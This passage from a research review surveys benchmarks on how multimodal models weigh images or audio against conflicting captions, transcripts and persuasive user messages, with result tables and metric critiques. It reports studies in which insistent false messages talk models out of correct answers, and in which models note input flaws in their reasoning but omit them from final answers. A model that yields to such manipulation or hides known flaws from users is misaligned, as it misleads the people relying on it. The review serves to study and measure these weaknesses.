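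There is better evidence that models respond to how a prompt describes the text's reliability. When Billa described a transcript as deliberately corrupted, instead of saying that it might contain errors, text-following fell by 80%, so at least some text-following depends on how trustworthy the text appears. A dataset that presents a false caption without comment tests two things together: the model's leaning toward text and its tendency to treat user-supplied information as accurate. Varying the description of the caption, but not the caption itself, would help to separate them.

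### What models do when the question names a source

Telling the model which source to use removes much of this uncertainty, because it no longer has to judge which one to believe. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) ran the main study of this kind, *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, the year before their experiments with marker tokens. They paired labelled pictures from five collections with captions that gave a wrong label, chosen at random from the other labels in the same collection. A picture of a car might get the caption "A photo of a horse." They then asked the model either what the image showed or what the caption said, with five answer options that included both labels.

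The four models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, were all open and had about 7 billion parameters. Adding a conflicting source to the relevant one made almost all of them do worse on every collection, whereas adding an agreeing source usually helped. Most wrong answers matched the label from the source that the question hadn't asked about.

The models differed in which source they favored. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had far more trouble reporting the caption than the image. LLaVA-1.5 leaned toward the caption on two collections. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the conflicting pairs depended heavily on the pictures.

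| Qwen2.5-VL is asked about | Pascal VOC (objects) | ImageNet100 (objects) | CUB-Color (bird colors) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CIFAR-100 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 91.7% | 88.3% | 59.4% | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| The caption | 86.0% | 86.6% | 78.1% | 98.3% | 98.4% |

This model's results on CIFAR alone would suggest a strong bias toward text, but on Pascal VOC it reports either source well and is slightly better with images. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels square, so weak visual evidence may explain some of the difference.

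These results complicate a finding from the same period by Deng and colleagues, who asked models only about the image and concluded that the models put "blind faith" in text. Hua and colleagues saw the same behavior in some of their tests, but by also asking about the caption, they found models that trusted the image too much. Questions about the image alone can't reveal that weakness.

The wording of the test may have added some confusion. Four of the six caption templates for the object collections contain the word "image" or "photo." After the caption "An image of a truck," a model could take "What is the class of the input image?" as a question about the caption. This can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL still reported the bird captions more accurately than the bird images, even though those captions contain neither word. It also had some difficulty with the bird images on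 their own.

A model's preference for image or text on questions that name a source may not carry over to questions that don't. In the multiple-choice version of *CLASH*, where the questions name no source, LLaVA-OneVision again favored the image (75.42% image-following and 22.96% text-following) and LLaVA-1.5 again favored the text. InstructBLIP, which had favored the image when questions named a source, followed the text more often than the image when it didn't report a conflict.

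Hua and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they lost information from one source. They trained probes to recover the image's label and the caption's label from the models' internal activations. On Pascal VOC, both probes were highly accurate after the early layers. Another probe could tell matching pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly by the final layers. The activations therefore contained the information needed for a correct answer, but Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

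The errors tracked the relative prominence of the two labels in the models' activations. The researchers sorted the activations into clusters and checked whether these matched the image labels or the caption labels. For Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, the clusters matched whichever source the question named. On CIFAR-100, they matched the captions even when the question was about the image. Across all models and datasets, the difference between how well the clusters matched each set of labels correlated closely with accuracy (r = 0.94).

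Hua and colleagues then intervened on single attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer. Multiplying one head's output by ten raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 44.5% and barely affected its reports of the captions. On Pascal VOC, the same change improved reports of both images and captions. They call this a router head because it seems to promote whichever source the question is about. Other heads always favored one source. Amplifying an image-favoring head helped with image questions but cut caption accuracy on Pascal VOC from 86.0% to 55.0%. The router head is evidence that the choice between sources depends partly on identifiable components, but even with it amplified, the model answered most CIFAR-10 image questions incorrectly.

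### Whether models notice a contradiction unprompted

If no source should prevail, a good answer mentions the disagreement. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) tested whether models do this without a hint, and whether the results differ when the evidence is all in one modality or split across two.

They began with 500 photographs, each with a question and answer. For each photograph, GPT-4o wrote one description that agreed with it on the question and another that contradicted it. An image generator, DALL-E 3, then turned the contradictory description into a picture. This let Wu and colleagues present the same disagreement in three ways:

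- The text-text version uses the two descriptions.
- The image-image version uses the photograph and the generated picture.
- The text-image version uses the photograph and the contradictory description.

The standard prompt contained only the evidence and the question. GPT-4o judged whether each reply indicated that the evidence was contradictory. Models recognized about 90% of conflicts within one modality but as few as 3% of those split between text and image. These two figures probably come from different models, since the largest drop Wu and colleagues report is 65%. Every model did worse on the split version. Telling models to report any conflict, or asking them whether the sources gave the same answer, raised recognition rates but did not remove the gap.

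The matched design rules out poor vision as the only explanation for the low text-image scores, because models handled pairs of images well. However, the judge also counted a reply as detecting a conflict if it showed that different pieces of evidence suggested different answers. When asked "What is the person doing?" about two pictures, a model may describe each in turn, and the judge would count this as detection even if the model didn't recognize a contradiction. A photograph with a description is more likely to get a single answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from how models organize their replies.

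Wu and colleagues trace the gap to attention. In LLaVA-NeXT, one of the models they studied, text contributed more than images to the output of the attention heads, and shifting attention toward the images raised detection by 18%. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL on prompts that each paired a text task with an unrelated image task. This doubled its detection of text-image conflicts, although they did not design the training to include contradictions.

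*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,146 flawed questions built from existing tests in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and medicine. The flaws range from contradictions to missing images, and the prompts give no hint that anything is wrong. Three AI judges decided by majority whether a reply explicitly said that the input was faulty. On a sample of 180 questions, their verdicts on this agreed with those of human annotators 88% of the time.

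The 14 models, all from 2025, detected 33.2% of the flaws on average. The table shows detection rates for the three kinds of contradiction and, from a separate check, how often models wrongly objected to questions without flaws.

| Model | Within the text | Between text and image | Between images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.1% | 66.9% | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.5% | 70.1% | 20.8% | 1.25% |
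| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 21.8% | 3.1% | 1.56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.9% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.94% |
| Average of all 14 | 39.0% | 30.7% | 12.4% | |

Every model had the most trouble detecting contradictions between two images, and Gemini 3 Pro detected contradictions between text and images better than contradictions within text. Both results conflict with the idea that models generally detect contradictions more easily within one modality.

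Differences between the test items may explain much of the gap. Wu and colleagues used everyday photographs and presented the same disagreement in several forms. Li and colleagues made each kind of contradiction separately, and each of their image pairs consists of an original, often from a technical question, and an edited copy. Finding a changed detail in a diagram is harder than noticing that one person is skiing and another is snowboarding. Wu and colleagues' matched items are better evidence about the effect of splitting a disagreement across modalities. *MMPCBench* shows that this effect doesn't determine which contradictions are hardest in general.

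Qwen3-VL caught the most flaws overall, but it also flagged nearly one in five questions that had no flaw, so its high scores may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag questions. Gemini 3 Pro's 70.1% on text-image contradictions is more impressive because that model rarely raised a false alarm.

A low detection rate doesn't prove that a model failed to register the contradiction, because Li and colleagues count a silent correction as a miss. On the egg item, a model might detect the mismatch, rate the photograph as more reliable and answer "five" without comment. Its answer would look the same as that of a model that never processed the note.

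For five of the models, Li and colleagues could compare the reasoning text with the final answer. On average, these models identified 47% of the input flaws in their reasoning but only 28% in their final answers. Of the flaws identified in the reasoning, 46% went unmentioned in the answer, ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. Li and colleagues attribute this to models putting compliance first, but their scoring doesn't distinguish a model that ignored the problem from one that worked around it without saying so. These figures cover all kinds of flaws, so the share left unmentioned could be higher or lower for text-image contradictions alone. In a separate test on 120 flawed inputs, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the share left unmentioned from 27% to 19%.

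## Images against captions and passages

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that models favor text over images. In *Words or Vision*, they concluded that vision-language models, which take images and text, have "blind faith in text". Other researchers have since found models that favor the image on some tasks. Newer models also seem to follow false text less often, although differences between the tests make this hard to measure.

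### The "blind faith in text" experiments

Deng and colleagues started with 5,500 questions about images. They took 1,000 each from VQAv2 (everyday photographs), DocVQA (scanned documents) and MathVista (mathematics problems with figures). The other 2,500 were about which brand a web page belonged to. They asked every question once with each of three kinds of added text, making 16,500 test items.

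For the first three tasks, GPT-4o was given the image, the question and the correct answer, and wrote two similar descriptions, one true and one false. For a question about which green vegetable is on a pizza, the true description mentions green pepper slices and the false one mentions broccoli florets. The third kind of text was an unrelated Wikipedia passage. For the web pages, the text was the page's own code, and the false version added an invented brand name but kept the rest.

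The ten models tested were from 2024 or earlier. Every prompt warned that the text might contain errors, so any model that relied on the text did so despite the warning.

To measure the lean, they had each model answer from the image alone, from the text alone and from both. They kept only the items on which the two single-source answers differed. On those items, let p_txt be the share of combined answers that equal the text-only answer, and p_img the share that equal the image-only answer. The text preference ratio is then:

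p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

A ratio of 50% means no lean either way. The table gives the results with false text.

| Model | VQAv2 accuracy, no added text | VQAv2 accuracy, false text | Ratio, VQAv2 | Ratio, DocVQA | Ratio, MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88% | 68.17% | 9.58% | 3.21% | 29.14% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 27.09% | 17.96% | 48.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82% | 51.55% | 52.42% | 52.07% | 80.28% |
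| Claude Haiku | 50.08% | 25.54% | 82.70% | 47.67% | 77.42% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 29.22% | 37.41% | 70.23% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.33% | 49.29% | 59.40% | 57.20% | 60.63% |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.65% | 35.23% | 74.05% | 40.51% | 80.20% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96% | 42.87% | 67.56% | 82.69% | 67.64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.02% | 37.61% | 74.43% | 86.84% | 80.83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 85.52% | 87.77% | 84.19% |

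On the web pages, the ratio was under 1% for GPT-4o and 60% for Molmo-7B-D.

Deng and colleagues also count a high ratio with matching text as a sign of blind faith, which seems wrong. When the text is true and the model's answers from the image alone and the text alone differ, the model has usually misread the image, so it should follow the text. A model that can tell true text from false would have a high ratio with true text and a low one with false text. On VQAv2, GPT-4o's ratio was 69% with true text and 27% with false text, and Claude Sonnet's was 50% and 10%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's was 86% with both, so it is the only one of the three that can fairly be called "blind".

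The ratio can also mislead. Qwen2-VL-7B appears to favor the image on VQAv2, but false text cut its accuracy there by 35 percentage points, probably because the ratio ignores answers that match neither single-source answer. Deng and colleagues required exact matches when they selected the items, and if they compared the combined answers in the same way, "broccoli" and "green broccoli" would count as different. The model's ratio with matching text was even lower, at 13%, although that text raised its accuracy to 93%. The two ratios are too unreliable to support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen2-VL-7B relies on text more when the text is wrong.

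The false descriptions were also imperfect, since three models given only this text still answered 16% to 19% of the VQAv2 questions correctly.

### What makes the lean stronger or weaker

Telling a model which source to use had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% with a prompt to focus on the text and 14.2% with a prompt to focus on the image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B is a better test because its ratio is consistent with its accuracy. The instruction to focus on the image lowered its ratio with false text from 86% to 79%. Billa got a much larger effect with audio by describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted, which gives a reason not to rely on it.

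Larger models did somewhat better. From the smallest to the largest of the three LLaVA-NeXT models, the VQAv2 ratio with false text fell from 86% to 74% to 68%. The gap between the ratios for true and false text, which measures discernment better, grew from about 1 point in the 7B model to 12 points in the 13B model and stayed there in the largest model.

To test relevance, Deng and colleagues used a keyword search to find passages that resembled the question but were unrelated to the image. The models followed the passage more when it resembled the question more closely, but the effect was modest. Molmo-7B-D's ratio was just over 10% for the closest matches.

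Phi-3.5 followed all three kinds of text more often when the text came before the image. It was the only model tested for order effects, so the effect could be larger, smaller or even reversed in other models.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, made by far the largest change. Deng and colleagues used only 1,000 examples. A fifth were text-only, a fifth were ordinary image questions, and the rest were image questions with true, false or irrelevant text in equal numbers. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 with false text rose from 29% to 71%, and its ratio fell from 86% to 20%. It also benefited less from true text, with accuracy falling from 92% to 88%.

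The improvement carried over unevenly to tasks outside the training data. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose from 46% to 72% on the web pages, but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on MathVista. Without the text-only examples, models could reject text indiscriminately.

### Does the training data explain it?

Deng and colleagues suggest that models favor text because they train on far more text than images. Their argument is a theorem about a model that trains on N text-only examples and M multimodal ones and minimizes its average error over all of them. In simplified form, it sets these upper limits on the model's expected error:

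text-only error ≤ a_txt + M/(N + M) × ε + g

multimodal error ≤ a_mul + N/(N + M) × ε + g

Here a_txt and a_mul are the lowest errors this type of model could achieve on text-only and multimodal data. The term ε is the largest possible gap between a model's errors on the two kinds, and g shrinks as the total amount of data grows. If there are nine text-only examples for every multimodal one, ε has a weight of 0.1 in the first limit and 0.9 in the second. The guarantee is therefore weaker for multimodal data, and Deng and colleagues argue that this could lead models to favor text.

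This explanation is weak. A higher upper limit on the error doesn't mean the error itself is higher. Even if it were, multimodal examples contain both text and images, so we couldn't infer from a high error on them which part the model would follow in a conflict. The theorem also assumes the model learns from all the data at once, whereas most vision-language models start from a language model that has already finished its main training.

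Deng and colleagues don't vary the proportion of text in the original training data, which would test the data explanation directly. Their fine-tuning result suggests that the content of the examples matters more than the proportion. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples, some text-only, hardly changed the overall balance but removed most of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's lean toward text on VQAv2. The data explanation could still hold, because the last examples a model trains on can have an outsized influence.

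Habits learned from text seem to play some part in models' wrong answers about images. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, asked models to fill a blank in a caption such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the photograph, the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred its own guess to the correct word when it had only the caption. In all five models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families, wrong answers with the image present were more common when this preference was stronger. The captions contained no false statements, however, so this is evidence about learned expectations and not about reliance on supplied text.

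### Tasks on which models follow the image

Pezeshkpour and colleagues disputed the idea of a general lean toward text. They tested five models from 2024 on five kinds of item, changing the text by rule or by hand:

- In the graph items, a picture shows points joined by lines, and a table of numbers lists the same links. The question is whether two of the points are connected, and the edit changes the table.
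- The convexity items pair the plot of a function with its formula. Reversing the sign of every coefficient turns a convex function into a concave one.
- The root items pair a plot with a polynomial, and the edit changes one of the polynomial's roots (the values at which it equals zero).
- The science items are physics and chemistry questions with an altered description.
- The spatial items pair a photograph with a paragraph that reverses a relation such as "above".

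Their score is the percentage of image-supported answers minus the percentage of text-supported ones, so positive numbers mean a lean toward the image.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | +37.5 | +38.2 | −7.8 | +23.4 | +52.3 |
| Convexity | −7.8 | −39.8 | −53.9 | −53.5 | −65.2 |
| Roots | −44.4 | −29.0 | −29.4 | +56.8 | +42.3 |
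| Science | +6.0 | −44.4 | −46.4 | −42.4 | +19.1 |
| Spatial relations | −71.9 | −74.4 | −71.9 | −54.9 | +6.9 |

No model leans the same way on all five tasks except Llama 3.2, which always favors the text.

The models' reliance on text or images also changed with difficulty. Models mostly followed the formula when the polynomial was a straight line, and relied increasingly on the plot from degree 2 upward. For graphs with 32 or more lines, most models relied entirely on the image. The trend was less clear on other tasks. On convexity, longer formulas made the stronger models rely less on text but had mixed effects on the Qwen models.

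"Difficulty" here mostly means how hard the text is to use. The plots mark the roots in red, so a model can read them off at any degree, but solving the formula takes more work as the degree rises. GPT-4o found the roots with 98.8% accuracy from the plot alone and 34.7% from the formula alone, so following the plot was sensible.

The strong lean toward text on the spatial items may have a similar cause. Four of the models judged between 8% and 36% of the statements correctly from the photograph alone. GPT-4o judged 68% correctly and was the only model that didn't favor the text.

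Some of the scores may not reflect a preference. Qwen2-VL-72B answered about half of the graph questions correctly whether it was given the picture, the table or both. Guessing would do as well on true-or-false questions, yet the model's score is +38.2. A model that always answers "true" would get every connected graph right when the sources agree, so those items would pass Pezeshkpour and colleagues' filter. When the table is then edited so that the points aren't connected, the model's unchanged "true" would count as following the image.

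### Persuasive false text

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, present the false text as coming from an insistent user. They built their dataset, ConText-VQA, from 2,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, keeping the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly, so every model started at 100% accuracy.

The researchers chose the most plausible wrong option for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages in four styles arguing for it. In one photograph, the highest bird is in flight, but the messages argue that it is sitting. The first message just insists that it is. The second argues logically from the bird's folded wings and the lack of motion blur. The third makes similar claims in the voice of an image-processing expert, and the fourth emphasizes how calm the bird looks. Each message also states that the answer should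 be "sitting" and not "flight".

The table shows accuracy after one message in each style, and the average after up to four rounds. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Zhang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning.

| Model | Insistence | Logical argument | Claimed expertise | Emotional appeal | Average after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
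| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% | 55.6% | 18.3% |

Across all 11 models and four styles, a single message cut accuracy by an average of 48 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that insistence works mainly on proprietary models. This is true of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the logical argument lowered accuracy more than insistence did for the other two proprietary models.

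These are large effects, but it isn't clear that they measure a preference for text over images. A message that only insists on an answer contains no description of the photograph, so a model that adopts that answer may be deferring to the user. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that persuasion also sways language models when there is no image. Putting the same false statement in a caption, with nobody insisting on it, would help separate deference from trust in text.

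A reminder in the system prompt to check the image raised the four proprietary models' average accuracy by 4 to 9 points.

### Why the rates can't be compared

All three studies tested GPT-4o. When the text was false, the model's text preference ratio ranged from under 1% on web pages to 49% on mathematics. Its score in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study ranged from −65.2 to +52.3, and its accuracy after one false message in ConText-VQA ranged from 26.4% to 87.4%. The studies measured different things, so these results do not contradict each other.

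| | Deng and colleagues | Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the text | With a warning about errors | With an instruction to use or analyze both sources | As a user's firm opinion |
| False text | A description that implies a wrong answer | An altered formula, table or description | An argument that names the wrong answer and rejects the right one |
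| Answer format | Mostly a word or short phrase | An explanation, then an answer | One of the listed options |
| Items counted | Those with different image-only and text-only answers | Those the model gets right when the sources agree | Those all 11 models get right at the start |
| Answers that match neither source | Left out | Counted for neither side | Counted as wrong |

The treatment of undecided answers alone can lead to very different conclusions about a model. Suppose a model gives 30 text-supported answers, 20 image-supported answers and 50 that match neither on 100 items that it originally answered correctly. Its text preference ratio is 60%, a moderate lean toward text. It scores −10 on Pezeshkpour and colleagues' scale, which is close to neutral. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 20%.

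Publishing the three counts would solve that problem, but a benchmark's rate would still depend heavily on the kind of false text its makers wrote. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (Le Thi Thanh, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, changing only the added text while keeping the image, question and answer options fixed. Text that contradicted the image without favoring any option usually did little harm. False text that described the scene in a way that fitted one wrong option, without naming it, lowered accuracy by up to 53.1%.

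### Results on newer models

In October 2026, Barua and colleagues ran the closest repeat of the original experiment, reusing Deng and colleagues' false passages for 1,000 questions each from VQAv2 and DocVQA and adding questions from a third dataset. They compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the two competing answers, which ruled out any third answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma3-4B favored the text more than the newer Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash did. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B even favored the image on DocVQA. Barua and colleagues attribute much of the apparent preference for text to the passages providing stronger evidence.

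*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) uses 300 sets of unusual pictures to separate the influence of supplied text from that of memory. One picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the text in the question suggests six, and drones usually have four. The model chooses among the three numbers, so its answer agrees with the image, the text or common knowledge. The table covers 7 of the 11 open models tested.

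| Model | Image | Supplied text | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 13.7% | 52.1% |

The largest of these models rarely follow the supplied text. With common-knowledge answers excluded, as they would be in the text preference ratio, Qwen3-VL-2B follows the text 69% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B does so 9% of the time.

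Lu and colleagues conclude that memory is now a bigger problem than misleading text, but their answer format weakens this claim. The common-knowledge answer is always option A, which is also the correct answer in both checks a model must pass before an item counts. A model biased toward option A would therefore pass the checks and then appear to rely on memory. The comparison between image and text is more reliable because those two answers swap places between options B and C.

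Larger models were generally less likely to follow false text, as in Deng and colleagues' tests and Lu and colleagues' Qwen3-VL series. In ConText-VQA, average accuracy after one message rose from 42% for InternVL3-1B to 65% for InternVL3-8B. Le Thi Thanh and colleagues found exceptions on two of their datasets, where text that hinted at a wrong option did more damage to Qwen2.5-VL-7B than to the 3B version. They suggest that larger models may follow plausible hints more readily. If so, greater size may protect a model more from blunt false statements than from subtle ones.

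## Audio against transcripts and descriptions

The largest models on VTK-Bench followed false text about an image only about 2% of the time, but audio models did much worse in early tests. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven audio-language models false descriptions of recordings, and most of the models then got nearly every question wrong.

### False descriptions of a sound

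MCR-BENCH has 3,000 samples in three tasks. In the first, the model answers yes-or-no questions about everyday recordings, such as "Are people speaking?" In the second, it names a vocal sound, such as a cough or a sigh. In the third, it names the speaker's emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*.

Each recording comes with a question and three descriptions. GPT-4o used the question and its answer to write a true description ("There are people speaking") and a false one ("There are no people speaking"). The third describes an unrelated recording. The prompt says that the description may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models with the recording alone and with the false description added.

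| Model | Sound questions, alone | Sound questions, false text | Vocal sounds, alone | Vocal sounds, false text | Emotions, alone | Emotions, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 87.8% | 1.7% | 60.1% | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 87.5% | 1.5% | 85.4% | 11.8% | 41.8% | 0.0% |
| SALMONN-7B | 62.2% | 1.7% | 60.5% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 0.1% |
| Gazelle | 60.5% | 3.5% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 44.9% | 0.0% |
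| Audio-Flamingo2 | 68.0% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 30.8% | 15.9% |

Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 50%, so Qwen-Audio-Chat's score of 1.7% means it gave the description's answer almost every time.

The emotion scores are weaker evidence of a preference for text, because no model identified even half of the emotions correctly from the recording alone. When a model can't recognize anger in a speaker's voice, using a description is somewhat reasonable, even if the description might be wrong.

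Of the seven models, Audio-Flamingo2 best resisted false descriptions on the sound questions and the emotions. It relied less on descriptions in general, since true descriptions raised its accuracy on the sound questions to only 90.4%, while five of the other six models reached at least 99%. It hardly resisted false descriptions of vocal sounds at all, perhaps because it recognized so few of these sounds from the audio alone.

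### The Text Influence Rate

Wang and colleagues summarize these changes with the Text Influence Rate. For false descriptions, their printed formula is:

Text Influence Rate = (answers that change from correct to incorrect) / (all samples)

The published values can't come from this formula, because only answers that were correct from the recording alone can become wrong. Qwen-Audio-Chat has a rate of 98.3% on the sound questions, but it answered only 87.8% of them correctly from the recording alone. Gazelle has a rate of 100% on vocal sounds, but it answered only 18.2% of those questions correctly.

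The published values fit if the denominator is the number of initially correct answers. Out of every 1,000 sound questions, Qwen-Audio-Chat got 878 right at first. If 863 of those answers became wrong, the rate is 863/878, or 98.3%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 86.3%. For true descriptions, the formula counts wrong answers that become right, and the published values fit if the denominator is the number of initially wrong answers.

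Read this way, the rate for false text is the share of right answers that a false description overturns. This rate can be based on few items, as Gazelle's 100% is. Comparing it with the rate for true text shows whether a model distinguishes true descriptions from false ones. On the sound questions, Audio-Flamingo2 did so to some extent: true descriptions corrected 82.5% of its wrong answers, and false ones overturned 58.7% of its right answers. For Qwen-Audio-Chat, the rates were 100% and 98.3%.

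### Prompts, fine-tuning and newer models

Wang and colleagues tried three prompts on Qwen2-Audio-Instruct. When asked to think step by step or to prioritize the recording, the model still scored about 2% on the sound questions with false descriptions. Warning it about its tendency to trust text raised accuracy from 1.5% to 6.9% in their results table, although their prose gives 17.4%. None of the prompts made much difference on the other two tasks.

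Fine-tuning on 1,000 mismatched pairs from the sound and emotion tasks helped more. With false descriptions, accuracy rose to 42.1% on the sound questions and from 0% to 43.8% on emotions, about the same as the original model's accuracy from those recordings alone. On vocal sounds, which the training did not include, it rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%. Accuracy with true descriptions fell on all three tasks, including from 100% to 60.6% on emotions, so the model had partly learned to ignore descriptions.

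The fine-tuned model may also have become worse at answering from audio. On the sound questions, its Text Influence Rate is 18.7% and its accuracy is 42.1%. Whichever denominator the rate uses, these figures imply that the model got no more than about 61% right from the recording alone. But it scored 89.2% with an irrelevant description, so one of these figures may be wrong.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, reran the three tasks on five open models and also tested them on a set of altered English transcripts. They compared each model's preferred answer for the same recording with and without the false text. On 64.1% of items, the model preferred the answer supported by the recording until the false text was added, then switched to the text's answer. Many of these errors therefore occur even though the model can get the answer from the recording alone. Wang and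 colleagues also found signs of the conflict in one model's internal activations.

Newer models vary a lot. On the sound questions, Qwen3-Omni followed the false description 54% of the time and Voxtral-Small 98%, compared with 96.5% for the older Qwen2-Audio.

### Transcripts with one altered fact

A transcript, unlike a description, is supposed to repeat the words in a recording, so changing one word is enough to create a conflict. Billa built the ALME benchmark this way from short recordings in Common Voice, a public collection of natural speech. It has 57,602 items in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. For each transcript, Billa changed a number, an adjective or a time, or added or removed a negation. In one item, the speaker mentions "his three daughters", the transcript has "his two daughters", and the model must choose between three and two.

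Native speakers checked 40 items each in English, Japanese and Portuguese and accepted 90% to 97.5% of them. No native speakers checked the other five languages, although a language model reviewed every item.

Because the prompt instructs the model to answer from what it hears, following the transcript is always an error here. Billa measures it with the Text Dominance Ratio:

Text Dominance Ratio = (text-following answers) / (text-following answers + audio-following answers)

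Suppose a model gives the transcript's answer on 180 of 1,000 items, the recording's answer on 800 and an unusable reply on 20. Its ratio is 180/980, or 18.4%.

| Model | Accuracy, recording alone | Ratio, all languages | Ratio, English | Ratio, Chinese | Ratio, recording replaced by its transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
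| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% | Not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% | Not tested |

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) replicated the Qwen2-Audio result on a small scale in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*. They rebuilt 300 of the English items with synthetic speech, and the model followed the transcript 79.3% of the time. Billa's figure for synthetic English speech is 77.1%.

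### Replacing the recording with its transcript

The last column of the table comes from a control in which Billa replaced each recording with a transcript made by Whisper, a speech recognition system. The model then had two competing texts, with the same kind of statement about which one was reliable. Gemini's ratio fell from 16.6% to 1.6%, and GPT-4o's from 23.2% to 0.9%.

The control covers only the 53,747 items on which Whisper got the key word right, but this restriction can't explain the gap. Even if Gemini and GPT-4o had followed the altered transcript on all 3,855 other items, Gemini's ratio on the 53,747 would still be about 10.6% and GPT-4o's would be 17.7%.

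The control shows that both models understand the questions and can reject an altered transcript when the competing words are also written down, so their text-following on these items is not a general failure to follow instructions. The control doesn't show why the models do worse with sound.

Billa argues that poor audio comprehension isn't the reason. Gemini answers more questions correctly from the recordings (97.2%) than from Whisper's transcripts (93.9%). GPT-4o, however, does better with the transcripts, and across the four models the ratio rises as accuracy from the recordings falls.

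A rough calculation suggests how much hearing could matter. With two options, a guessing model is right half the time, so GPT-4o's 7.3% error rate could mean that it guessed on 14.6% of the recordings. If it relied on the transcript for all of those, they would account for more than half of its 23.2%. By the same reasoning, guessing would account for 5.6 of Gemini's 16.6 points.

So errors in recognizing the audio could explain a good part of GPT-4o's result but much less of Gemini's. They explain Gemini's results in Chinese even less well, because it answers almost as many questions correctly from the recording alone in Chinese (96.2%) as in English (97.7%), yet follows the transcript four times as often in Chinese. Gao and colleagues found an even wider gap in English with Qwen3-Omni, which answered 99% of their questions correctly from the recording alone but followed the altered transcript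 75% of the time. Their printed example prompt has no warning about the text, which may have raised that rate.

A model that identifies spoken words accurately may still be only moderately confident that a recording says "three". That is enough to choose correctly between "three" and "two", but not enough to outweigh a written "two". Audio is also harder to compare with a transcript than a second transcript would be, because two transcripts can be matched word by word. The control removes both difficulties at once, so it can't show which matters more. *Who Wins the Conflict?* reports that images, like text, often override audio in models that accept them.

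As future work, Billa proposes the reverse test, in which the model must follow the transcript and ignore the recording. Hua and colleagues' caption questions showed why such a test matters.

### Languages and kinds of change

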